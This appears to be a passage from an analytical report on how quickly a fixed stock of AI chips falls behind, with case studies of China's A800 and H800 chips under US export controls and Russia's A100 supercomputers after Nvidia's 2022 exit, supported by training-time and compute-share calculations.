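The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, while a GB200 is about 2.3 times as fast. If an operator gave every chip an equal amount of work, the GB200s would spend more than half their time waiting, and the cluster would lose about 14% of its total speed. If the operator left the GB200s out, the run would lose about 25% of the cluster's speed, though those chips could do something else. Neither loss would make the site useless for training. This calculation is rough, and the network and software may cause worse problems in practice. But xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1, so the claim in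 the Tom's Hardware headline that the site's design "couldn't be used to train Grok" can't be true of those earlier models.

Even a perfectly uniform cluster needs enough total speed to finish in an acceptable time. The minimum is

days = FLOP / (chips × peak speed × utilization × 86,400),

where utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips sustain and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, 200,000 of them do about 7.9×10^19 operations per second. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, then takes 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days.

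If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the same 200,000 chips would need a year to match the largest run made one year after Grok 4, and five years to match the largest made two years after. At that rate the largest run doubles in size about every five months, so an owner who accepts a run twice as long can match the largest runs for only about five more months. During the longer run the cluster can do nothing else, and the model may be out of date when it is finished.

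### How far to trust the extrapolation

Fivefold is the upper end of Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Epoch warned that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. No public compute estimates exist for the closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the trend has continued.

This is open to some doubt, because OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. A company's newest and best model is no longer necessarily the one trained with the most compute. The table therefore shows how long 200,000 H100s would need at several growth rates.

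| Growth of the largest runs | To match Grok 4 | To match the largest run one year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 73 days | 1 year | 5 years |
| 4-fold a year | 73 days | 10 months | 3.2 years |
| 3.3-fold a year | 73 days | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 73 days | 6 months | 15 months |

In the 3.3-fold row, training runs grow only as fast as the largest single sites have. The slowest row, 2.5-fold, is close to the growth of the world's stock of computing power. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories' computing power to grow faster than the world's for a few years, after which its growth would depend on the pace of chip production. The slowest row would then become more realistic.

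The planned data centers provide another check. If Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, it could do a run five times the size of Grok 4's in about 66 days at the same utilization, so the one-year figure in the top row is well within reach of existing hardware. At fivefold annual growth, a run 25 times the size of Grok 4's would be due in mid-2027. That run would take about eleven months on Colossus 2. It would take about 100 days at Hyperion, but couldn't start there until January 2028. A second year of fivefold growth would therefore need larger sites than the ones in Epoch AI's data, longer runs, or several sites at once.

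A model can be trained across several data centers, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. When rivals can do this, their largest training run is no longer limited by the size of their largest site, and a lone cluster falls behind sooner. SpaceX's reported difficulties suggest that joining sites with different chips is harder. A government that had seized one campus would probably have no second site of similar size to connect to it.

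The shift toward reinforcement learning could help older clusters. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Much of the computation goes into generating those attempts, which is inference. Separate groups of chips can do this work, exchanging data with the training cluster much less often than in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Older or mixed chips can therefore contribute to a new model without slowing down the other chips. Reinforcement learning also makes the 73-day estimate less certain, because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of it and chips generating text often run well below 40% of their peak speed.

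If the whole run used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, 200,000 H100s could finish it in 37 days. 8-bit arithmetic also doubles the speed of newer Nvidia chips, so using it would shorten every entry in the table without changing how fast an older cluster falls behind.

The calculation suggests that the first phase of Stargate UAE would be too small for a timely frontier run from the start. Its projected 250,000 H100e could match Grok 4's training run in about 59 days. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if the largest runs grew fivefold a year, the largest in December 2026 would be almost ten times the size of Grok 4's. Matching that run would take about 19 months, or more than ten months if growth were 3.3-fold a year. Even with better training methods, a government that wanted to match the newest models would already be behind when it seized the campus.

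### How companies divide their computing power

AI companies use chips for final training runs, for experiments to find out which methods work, and for serving customers. The best recent figures come from Anthropic's autumn 2026 prospectus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. In the first half of 2025, the share was at most 44%, and total spending was about a quarter as large.

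Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or two-thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Most of the small remainder paid for free access. Anthropic does not publish a split between final training runs and experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI put about $5 billion of the roughly $7 billion it spent on computing in 2024 into research and development, and that the final training runs of released models made up only a minority of that $5 billion.

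The split between research and inference is less clear than it looks in these numbers. Chips do inference when Anthropic's engineers use Claude and when models generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Cloud companies also run Claude for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks counting this work would raise Anthropic's total computing power by roughly a quarter.

At larger companies, much of the computing has little to do with frontier models. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025 went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI concludes that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

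A cluster too small for the largest training runs still has plenty of work to do, because experiments and customer requests come in separate pieces that a company can run wherever it has chips. Anthropic is well prepared for this because it already uses processors from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and treats all its computing as a single shared resource.

One transfer does not show that old clusters normally move from training to inference. Newer chips are better at inference too, often by a wider margin than in training. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 when its customers wanted more than it could supply, so nearly any working accelerator was worth having. If there had been a surplus of new chips, the same machines might have been much harder to rent out.

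xAI could also give up Colossus 1 for training because it had Colossus 2. A government with a single seized cluster would have to fit everything onto the same chips. Suppose it had 200,000 H100s, set aside 27% for serving users, as Anthropic does at most, and used half of the rest for experiments. A run the size of Grok 4's would then take about 200 days instead of 73.

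## China's A800 and H800 chips: a generation cut off in 2023

In October 2023, the United States changed its export rules and ended Nvidia's sales of the A800 and H800 to Chinese companies, leaving them with a fixed stock of these chips. Nvidia had designed both chips to comply with the earlier rules and had sold them over the previous year. The companies had bought the chips legally and kept using them, so the cutoff differs from a seizure. But it provides three years of evidence on what happens to a generation of chips after its supply ends, including a well-documented model that DeepSeek trained on H800s.

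### Two export rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to export the fastest AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a limit for arithmetic and a limit for the speed of its links to other chips. BIS scores arithmetic by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The arithmetic limit was 4,800, and an A100 scores 4,992 and an H100 about 15,800. The link limit was 600 gigabytes per second, which the A100 just reached.

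Nvidia's A800 and H800 are essentially the A100 and H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, which run at 400 gigabytes per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the two chips "barely downgraded". The slower links hurt large training runs most, but they don't change a chip's H100e.

A year later BIS stopped considering the speed of a chip's links, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out was the feature Nvidia had altered for China. BIS also added a limit on performance density (arithmetic relative to the size of the chip) so that buyers couldn't simply combine many smaller chips. The H800 now exceeded the arithmetic limit more than threefold, and its slow links no longer exempted it.

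In a filing of 17 October 2023, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the products that would need export licences. The rule was due to take effect a month later, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the controls on its data-center chips applied immediately (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). That left Chinese buyers six days between the announcement and the cutoff. The same rule required licences for exports to the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is now building Stargate UAE.

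### The size of the stock

Epoch AI estimates the quarterly sales of both chips from Nvidia's revenue.

| Quarter | A800 chips | H800 chips | Together, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 28,000 | — | 9,000 |
| Q1 2023 | 29,000 | 7,000 | 17,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 26,000 | 32,000 | 41,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 28,000 | 57,000 | 66,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 9,000 | 20,000 | 23,000 |
| Total | 121,000 | 116,000 | 155,000 |

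If Epoch AI's quarterly errors all run in the same direction, the true total could be as low as about 123,000 H100e or as high as about 194,000. Sales were still rising when they stopped. At the third-quarter 2023 pace, Chinese customers would have doubled their total purchases in about seven more months.

Epoch AI's table lists 1.57 million H100e worldwide up to the end of 2023, of which A800s and H800s made up 9.8%. That percentage is too high because the table leaves out chips sold before 2022 and several makers' chips before 2024. If the missing chips came to a quarter of those listed, the share would be 7.9%.

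In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, of which the same chips made up about 1%. Epoch AI later estimated the total at 20 million for the end of 2025, which lowers their share to 0.8%. If the total sold reaches about 52 million by the end of 2026, as projected for the Stargate UAE calculation, their share will fall to 0.3%.

The fall from 9.8% to 0.8% in two years gives a half-life of six and a half months, or about seven if the starting share was 7.9%. This is slightly shorter than the half-lives calculated earlier for recent growth rates, because the world stock was still small at the end of 2023. The calculation assumes that no A800 or H800 has failed.

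### China's other computing power

China as a whole was never frozen in the same way. ChinaTalk added up every source of computing power available to Chinese companies, apparently as of about the end of 2025.

| Source | Estimate in H100e |
|---|---|
| A100s and similar AMD chips, bought before the 2022 rule | 63,000 |
| A800s and H800s | 155,000 |
| H20s and similar AMD chips, bought after the 2023 rule | 245,000 |
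| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

The A800s and H800s make up only 5% of ChinaTalk's total. If Chinese companies had gained no computing power after October 2023, they would have had about 218,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 1.1% of the world's chips. ChinaTalk's total is thirteen times as large, but it is a rough figure, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. Its two least certain entries are smuggling and rental.

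Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, its next chip design for China, before the United States restricted that chip too in April 2025. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) alone, the H20s added more computing capacity than the A800 and H800 had.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, which is higher than ChinaTalk's figure. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers and from the number and size of the dealers selling them in China. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100e, though many remain unproven in court. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of the missing chips come to light, and its 90% range for the total is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

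Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. These chips may not reach their rated speed in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers in China will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

Rented capacity could soon stop growing. In November 2026, BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access to American chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million points on the BIS arithmetic scale, equivalent to only about 760 H100s. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if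 their owner later begins renting them to such a company. More than a third of ChinaTalk's total is rented, so if BIS refuses the licences, a second and much larger part of China's computing power could become a fixed stock. Because this part is outside China, its users could also lose it altogether.

### What DeepSeek did with H800s

The best-known product of the frozen stock is V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek noted that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

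DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which V3 outperformed. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out seven months after V3, is 150 times V3's total.

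To work around the slow links, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data between chips, and it scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. It also did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which was unusual at that scale. Despite the slow links, each chip sustained about 35% of its peak 16-bit speed, not far below the 40% assumed for H100s in earlier calculations. The links required extra engineering and reduced speed somewhat, but they didn't prevent a competitive run on 2,048 chips. A run on 50,000 chips would have depended on them much more.

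Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than 2% of the 116,000 H800s in China. Together, those chips could supply the same number of chip-hours in about a day, although they belong to many companies and are in many places.

The chips stayed in use for training long after the cutoff. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that it used 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, at a cost of about $294,000. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2 on H800s and released it in July 2025, 21 months after sales ended. Judging by its published size and training data, K2 took about as much computing as V3.

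### The models of 2026

Much less is known about the hardware behind DeepSeek V4, which came out in April 2026. In February, Reuters reported a senior American official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which no one can legally export to China. The official gave no public evidence. H200s imported under the new American policy can't have contributed much, because hardly any had reached China by July.

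DeepSeek could have trained V4 on old chips, but the size of the run doesn't show whether it did. DeepSeek says the larger version, V4 Pro, uses about 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. That implies roughly 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have done this in about five months, and a few thousand more would have cut that to two. But faster chips would also have let DeepSeek run more experiments beforehand.

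Zhipu, a Beijing developer, announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, a relatively small model that generates pictures, entirely on Huawei hardware. But China's import policy suggests that officials still see Nvidia's chips as better for training large models. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference.

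Most estimates put Chinese models well under a year behind American ones. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading closed models, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, put the gap at about eight months. Neither is a neutral judge. Both estimates also date from the spring, and developers in both countries have released newer models since.

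Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. A lag in months can look small beside that difference. Developers can make up for part of such a gap by using their chips more efficiently.

### Why the same chips can train better models

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

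Estimates of efficiency gains for language models vary widely. Ho and colleagues, in a 2024 study at Epoch AI, found that the computing needed for a fixed level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at how much less computing later models needed to match the benchmark scores of earlier ones and got estimates as high as 60-fold a year. He described his analysis as quick and possibly mistaken. The two results measure different things, because Scher's comparison also counts the help a developer gets from an existing model by learning from its published methods or training on its answers, which the original developer didn't have.

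The gains also appear to be uneven. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) traced most of the measured progress to changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If that is right, the owner of a modest cluster gains less than the headline rate suggests.

Pilz and colleagues examine who benefits when training becomes more efficient, adapting an argument about data efficiency from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Through the access effect, a given capability requires less investment each year, so more developers can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given investment produces a better model each year. Developers with the most computing power also benefit from the performance effect, so they reach each new capability first and have usually moved on by the time others catch up.

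In their model, the performance p of an AI system depends on the money i spent on training it:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here f_h converts money into computing, and f_a converts computing into performance. Both improve over time for a developer who can buy new chips. An owner with a frozen stock cannot buy better hardware, so it gets no benefit from f_h and can gain only through f_a.

This makes it possible to estimate how quickly such an owner falls behind. Suppose the computing needed for a fixed capability falls k-fold a year, while the computing in the leaders' largest runs grows m-fold a year. If the leaders used R times as much computing for a model as the owner can afford, the owner can match that model after ln R / ln k years. With a tenth of the leaders' computing, that takes about two years if k is 3 and about seven months if k is 60. But the leaders' next model, a year later, will have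 used m times as much, so the owner needs longer to match it. Over time, the owner's lag grows each year by

ln m / (ln m + ln k) years.

| Yearly fall in computing needed (k) | Lag added per year if leaders' runs grow 5-fold | If they grow 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 3 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 2 months |

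An owner with a fixed stock of chips therefore keeps training better models, but its lag behind the leaders grows in every row, by less than a year per year. Faster algorithmic progress slows this growth but doesn't stop it unless the leaders stop scaling up.

### How the argument fits China

V3 is a clear case of the access effect. A company with 2,048 cut-down chips built a better model than GPT-4, which had been the world's leading model when it appeared 21 months earlier. V3 needed about a sixth of GPT-4's computing, which is what a threefold yearly improvement would predict for a model of equal quality. Since V3 was better, the true improvement was larger.

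The performance effect was just as clear, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers could apply them on clusters many times larger. Grok 4 is one sign of how much the leaders had scaled up by the following summer. Pilz and colleagues expected the gap to widen this way because the leaders keep increasing their spending while most others can't.

China's lag has been steadier than a frozen stock of chips would suggest. If the stock had been frozen in October 2023, the table implies that China's models would have fallen roughly another year and a half behind by the spring of 2026, assuming a threefold yearly improvement and fivefold yearly growth in the leaders' runs. Even with a 60-fold yearly improvement, they would have fallen about eight months further behind. But the estimates for V4 are close to the average lag since 2023. The most obvious explanation is that China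 kept adding computing power through H20s, smuggling, rental and Huawei. Chinese developers may also have gained by training on the output of American models, and the largest American runs may have grown less than fivefold a year. These explanations are hard to separate, so the steady lag doesn't show how well a truly frozen stock would have done.

Pilz and colleagues name several conditions that change their result. If leading companies keep their methods secret, as they increasingly do, efficiency gains spread more slowly to everyone else. Releasing a model's parameters has the opposite effect, because others no longer have to train the model themselves. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. On such tasks the leaders' advantage shrinks, and a stock of old chips can catch up. Their example is a voice system that only has to recognize a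 fixed set of commands. In direct competition, however, such as trading on financial markets, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

### The dispute over the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a generation behind Blackwell, to approved customers in China. Blackwell stayed off limits. BIS formalized the change in January 2026 by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, sales could not reduce supply in the United States, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government also collected a 25% tariff on them.

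Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controls should change as technology does and that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that a ban helps Nvidia's Chinese competitors. On this view, a buyer who depends on Nvidia's older chips poses less risk than one who has learned to do without them.

Critics look at the amount of computing power instead. The Institute for Progress notes that the H200 exceeds the current control threshold almost tenfold. It does 6.7 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell in China. Older chips are also not much of a handicap for a buyer who can get enough of them and pay more for electricity and networking.

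The number of generations a chip is behind is a poor measure of the risk, partly because it changes while the policy stays the same. By November 2026, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* described the H200 as two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, but its usefulness for training hadn't fallen in that time. Quantity is the better measure. A delivery of 600,000 H200s would be 1.5% of a world stock of 40 million H100e, but it would be more than Huawei made in all of 2025 (about 530,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimates) and almost four times the whole stock of A800s and H800s.

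Regular sales matter more than a single delivery because a country that can buy last-generation chips every year stays a generation behind, while one with a fixed stock falls further behind each year. The critics are right that such sales could add a lot to Chinese training capacity, at least while Huawei's output is small.

Huang's claim about competitors is harder to assess because Beijing has been promoting domestic chips regardless of what Washington allows. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the approvals came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. But prices suggest that many buyers still prefer Nvidia's chips. According to CNA, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier.

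### What has reached China

Few H200s arrived in the first half of 2026. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first known deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James reports that each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

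By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to one of CNA's sources. If "several" means five, the mainland gained about 50,000 H100e, equal to a third of the A800 and H800 stock. These chips matter more to a single developer than to China's share of the world total. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H200s could repeat the V3 run in ten days, complete a run the size of V4 Pro's in a month, and complete one the size of Grok 4's in four years.

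Two of CNA's sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the $25,000 per chip that Epoch AI uses for Hopper, those chips would cost $15 billion. But Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would pay for about 96,000 chips at that price. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, or the sources' number may be too high.

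On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, a Russian-language report on her CNBC interview, quotes her as saying that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 anywhere. If so, the company may be retiring an old product, and the chips in Hong Kong could be the last large batch available to Chinese buyers. Those buyers have already turned to Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but need no special permission from Washington. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

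## Russia's A100 supercomputers since 2022

Russia is the closest real case to a seized cluster cut off from its supplier. In 2021 Russian companies installed five clusters of Nvidia A100s, and in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Nvidia stopped shipping to the country. Although the companies owned their clusters, they were left in much the same position as a government that had seized a foreign one, with working hardware but no further shipments from Nvidia.

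### The five clusters

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, owns three of the clusters. The state-controlled bank Sber and the telecom operator MTS own one each. All five appeared in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November.

| System | Owner | A100s | H100e | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 | 501 | 19 | 101 |
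| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 | 343 | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 | 345 | 40 | 161 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | about 792 | 249 | 43 | 167 |
| Grom | MTS | about 160 | 50 | 294 | off the list |

The older ranks come from ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021) and the newer ones from TOP500 (2026). Grom entered the TOP500 list at 240th, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Russian telco MTS reveals Grom supercomputer*. Its speed of 2.26 petaflops is now too low for the list, since the slowest system now on it runs at 2.66 petaflops (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026).

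The chip counts for Yandex are from Yandex's *Supercomputers* and two entries in the Moscow technology directory ICT.Moscow, *Galushkin* (2021) and *Lyapunov* (2021). The other two counts are estimates based on the number of cores TOP500 lists. A server with eight A100s and two 64-core processors counts as 992 cores, so Christofari Neo's 98,208 cores imply 99 servers and 792 A100s. Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, Christofari Neo* gives the number as "more than 700". The method gives exactly the published number of servers for Galushkin, but four or five too few for Yandex's other two machines, probably because some servers weren't used in the speed test.

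The five clusters had about 4,700 A100s in total, equal to 1,490 H100e. That is a minimum for Russia, because owners don't have to enter their machines in the TOP500. Sber's older Christofari, which uses V100s, would add a little more. Christofari fell from 72nd in November 2021 to 257th in June 2026 in the full TOP500 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026).

The total is tiny by current standards. About 650 B300s, or nine of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would match it. The first phase of Stargate UAE should have almost 170 times as much computing power.

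### Nvidia's exit

Nvidia halted shipments to Russia in early March 2022, around the same time as Intel, AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Confirms Complete Russia Withdrawal*. Kholodnova's *The technology company "Nvidia" has finally left Russia* reports that it stopped selling and renewing licences for its cloud-gaming software in July. In September, the United States banned exports of the most advanced Nvidia and AMD accelerators to Russia and China, so Nvidia could no longer have restored supply just by reversing its own decision.

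On 3 October Nvidia announced that it was ceasing all activities in Russia. *Nvidia says it is ceasing all activities in Russia, relocating employees* (Lee, 2022) quotes the company's explanation that it could "no longer operate effectively there". Nvidia offered its Russian staff jobs in other countries. Leaving cost it little, since Russia accounted for only about 2% of its sales, according to Kholodnova.

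Chip deliveries to Russia ended in March 2022, so the loss of value of its fixed stock of chips is best measured from then. The Russian clusters were less than a year old, and the A100 was still Nvidia's best data-center chip. A government that seized a new AI campus today would start from a similar position.

### Two measures of decline

The Chervonenkis supercomputer ranked 19th in the world in 2021 (TOP500, 2021) and 25th a year later (TOP500, 2022). By June 2025 it had fallen to 79th but was still the highest-ranked Russian system (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Co-Founder Volozh's Dutch Tech Firm Unveils Second Supercomputer*, 2025). It ranked 101st in June 2026 and has probably not slipped much since, because only 27 new systems (TOP500, 2026) joined the November list, the fewest ever.

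Chervonenkis's TOP500 score has stayed at 21.53 petaflops since 2021. The list carries old results forward, so the entry is weak evidence that the whole machine still runs. The fastest computer on the list was about 21 times as fast as Chervonenkis in 2021 and 102 times as fast in June 2026. Chervonenkis's speed relative to the fastest computer therefore halved about every two years.

The five Russian clusters' share of the world's AI computing power halved an estimated every seven and a half to nine months between March 2022 and December 2026. The world total for March 2022 is only a rough estimate because Epoch AI's sales data begin that year. The world had between 1.6 and 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2023. If the stock had been growing between 2.3-fold and threefold a year, it was between 210,000 and 430,000 H100e in March 2022, and the Russian clusters had between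 0.35% and 0.7% of it. They have 0.004% of the 40 million H100e assumed for December 2026.

The two measures differ so much because the TOP500 ranks computers by a test called Linpack, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, while chips have improved fastest in the shorter formats that AI models use. Many of the largest AI clusters also never enter the ranking. Neither Colossus site is among the twenty fastest systems in Meuer and colleagues' list. A government that judged its seized cluster by this ranking would think it was falling behind much more slowly than it was.

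Kazakhstan, meanwhile, has been able to buy newer chips. Its Alem.Cloud and AI-Farabium systems, ranked 104th and 122nd in June 2026, together have about 860 H200s, judging by their core counts. They provide more than half as much AI computing power as all five Russian clusters combined, with less than a fifth as many chips.

### Chips from third countries

Russia still added some hardware to its stock after 2022. Citing Indian trade data, Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, worth $300 million, between April and August that year. Each XE9680 holds eight accelerators, and TOP500 lists several clusters that use the server with H100s or H200s.

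If all the servers were full, Russia received almost 8,900 accelerators in five months. The price of about $270,000 per server supports this, since eight H100s at $25,000 each would account for $200,000. If the accelerators were H100s, this one trade route brought in about six times as much computing power as the five clusters had. The trade data don't show who ended up with the servers, and some may have contained other accelerators.

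Together with the A100s, these chips come to about 10,400 H100e, or 0.026% of the assumed world stock in December 2026. That is still less than a tenth of the share the A100s alone had when Nvidia stopped shipping.

### What Russian companies have trained

The best-documented Russian training run, and one of the earliest, produced YaLM, an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters that Yandex published in June 2022. Yandex said it had trained the model for 65 days on 800 A100s, half as many as Chervonenkis has. The run took about 1.25 million chip-hours, equivalent to almost 400,000 hours on an H100, or a seventh of what DeepSeek later used for V3. Yandex must have bought the chips before the cutoff, and it may have finished the training before then too.

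Sber released GigaChat in April 2023, and Yandex added YandexGPT to its assistant, Alice, in May. Yandex introduced a successor family, Alice AI, in October 2025. The companies' announcements describe the models' size and quality in more detail than the chips behind them, so it is seldom possible to tell whether a model relied on an old cluster or newly imported hardware.

The table shows how long some well-known training runs would take at 40% of peak 16-bit speed. The five clusters have three owners and could not realistically work as one, so the middle column is a best case for the A100s.

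| Run | Chervonenkis alone | All five clusters | 8,900 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 6 months | 65 days | 11 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Grok 4 | 80 years | 27 years | 4.5 years |

The largest openly published Russian model was probably too large to train on the country's 2021 machines. In November 2025 Sber released the parameters of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which it said it had trained from scratch. The model has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them for each token, close to DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion. If Sber trained it on about as much text as DeepSeek used, Christofari Neo would have needed more than a year. Sber probably had access to other chips, which it could have bought before the cutoff, imported later or rented.

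It is hard to tell how good these models are because most published scores come from their developers, and few independent tests include both Russian and leading foreign models. MERA, the best-known Russian set of tests, comes from an industry alliance whose members include Sber and Yandex.

### Starting from Qwen

Russian companies have confirmed that they built models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. T-Bank, a large online bank, released T-Lite and T-Pro in December 2024 and named Qwen 2.5 as their base. Yandex said in February 2025 that it had started YandexGPT 5 Pro from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. It trained the smaller, 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch.

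T-Bank avoided most of the computing needed to train a large model by starting from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Alibaba says it trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that would take about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, or almost seven months on Chervonenkis. T-Bank trained its version on about 140 billion more tokens, mostly to improve its Russian. This took less than 1% as much computing, or about a day and a half on a cluster like Chervonenkis. T-Bank also needed computing for experiments and for the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, but little compared with the original run.

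Training time could also explain why Yandex built on a model that Alibaba had given away. Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Lite on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take Chervonenkis six weeks. A model four times the size would take about six months on the same amount of text. This doesn't prove that Yandex was short of chips, because a company with plenty of them might also prefer a free model to six months of training.

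An adapted model can also need less computing power to run. T-Bank's second version of T-Pro, based on Qwen 3, has a vocabulary that splits Russian text into fewer tokens, so the chips do less work to generate each page. This helps an owner who can't add more chips.

Developers who start from an open model depend on what its original developer chooses to publish. YandexGPT 5 Pro, which started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, came out five months after that model. If Alibaba stopped publishing its best models, Russian developers would have to find another base or go back to training from scratch, which is slow at that scale on their hardware.

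### How much does hardware explain?

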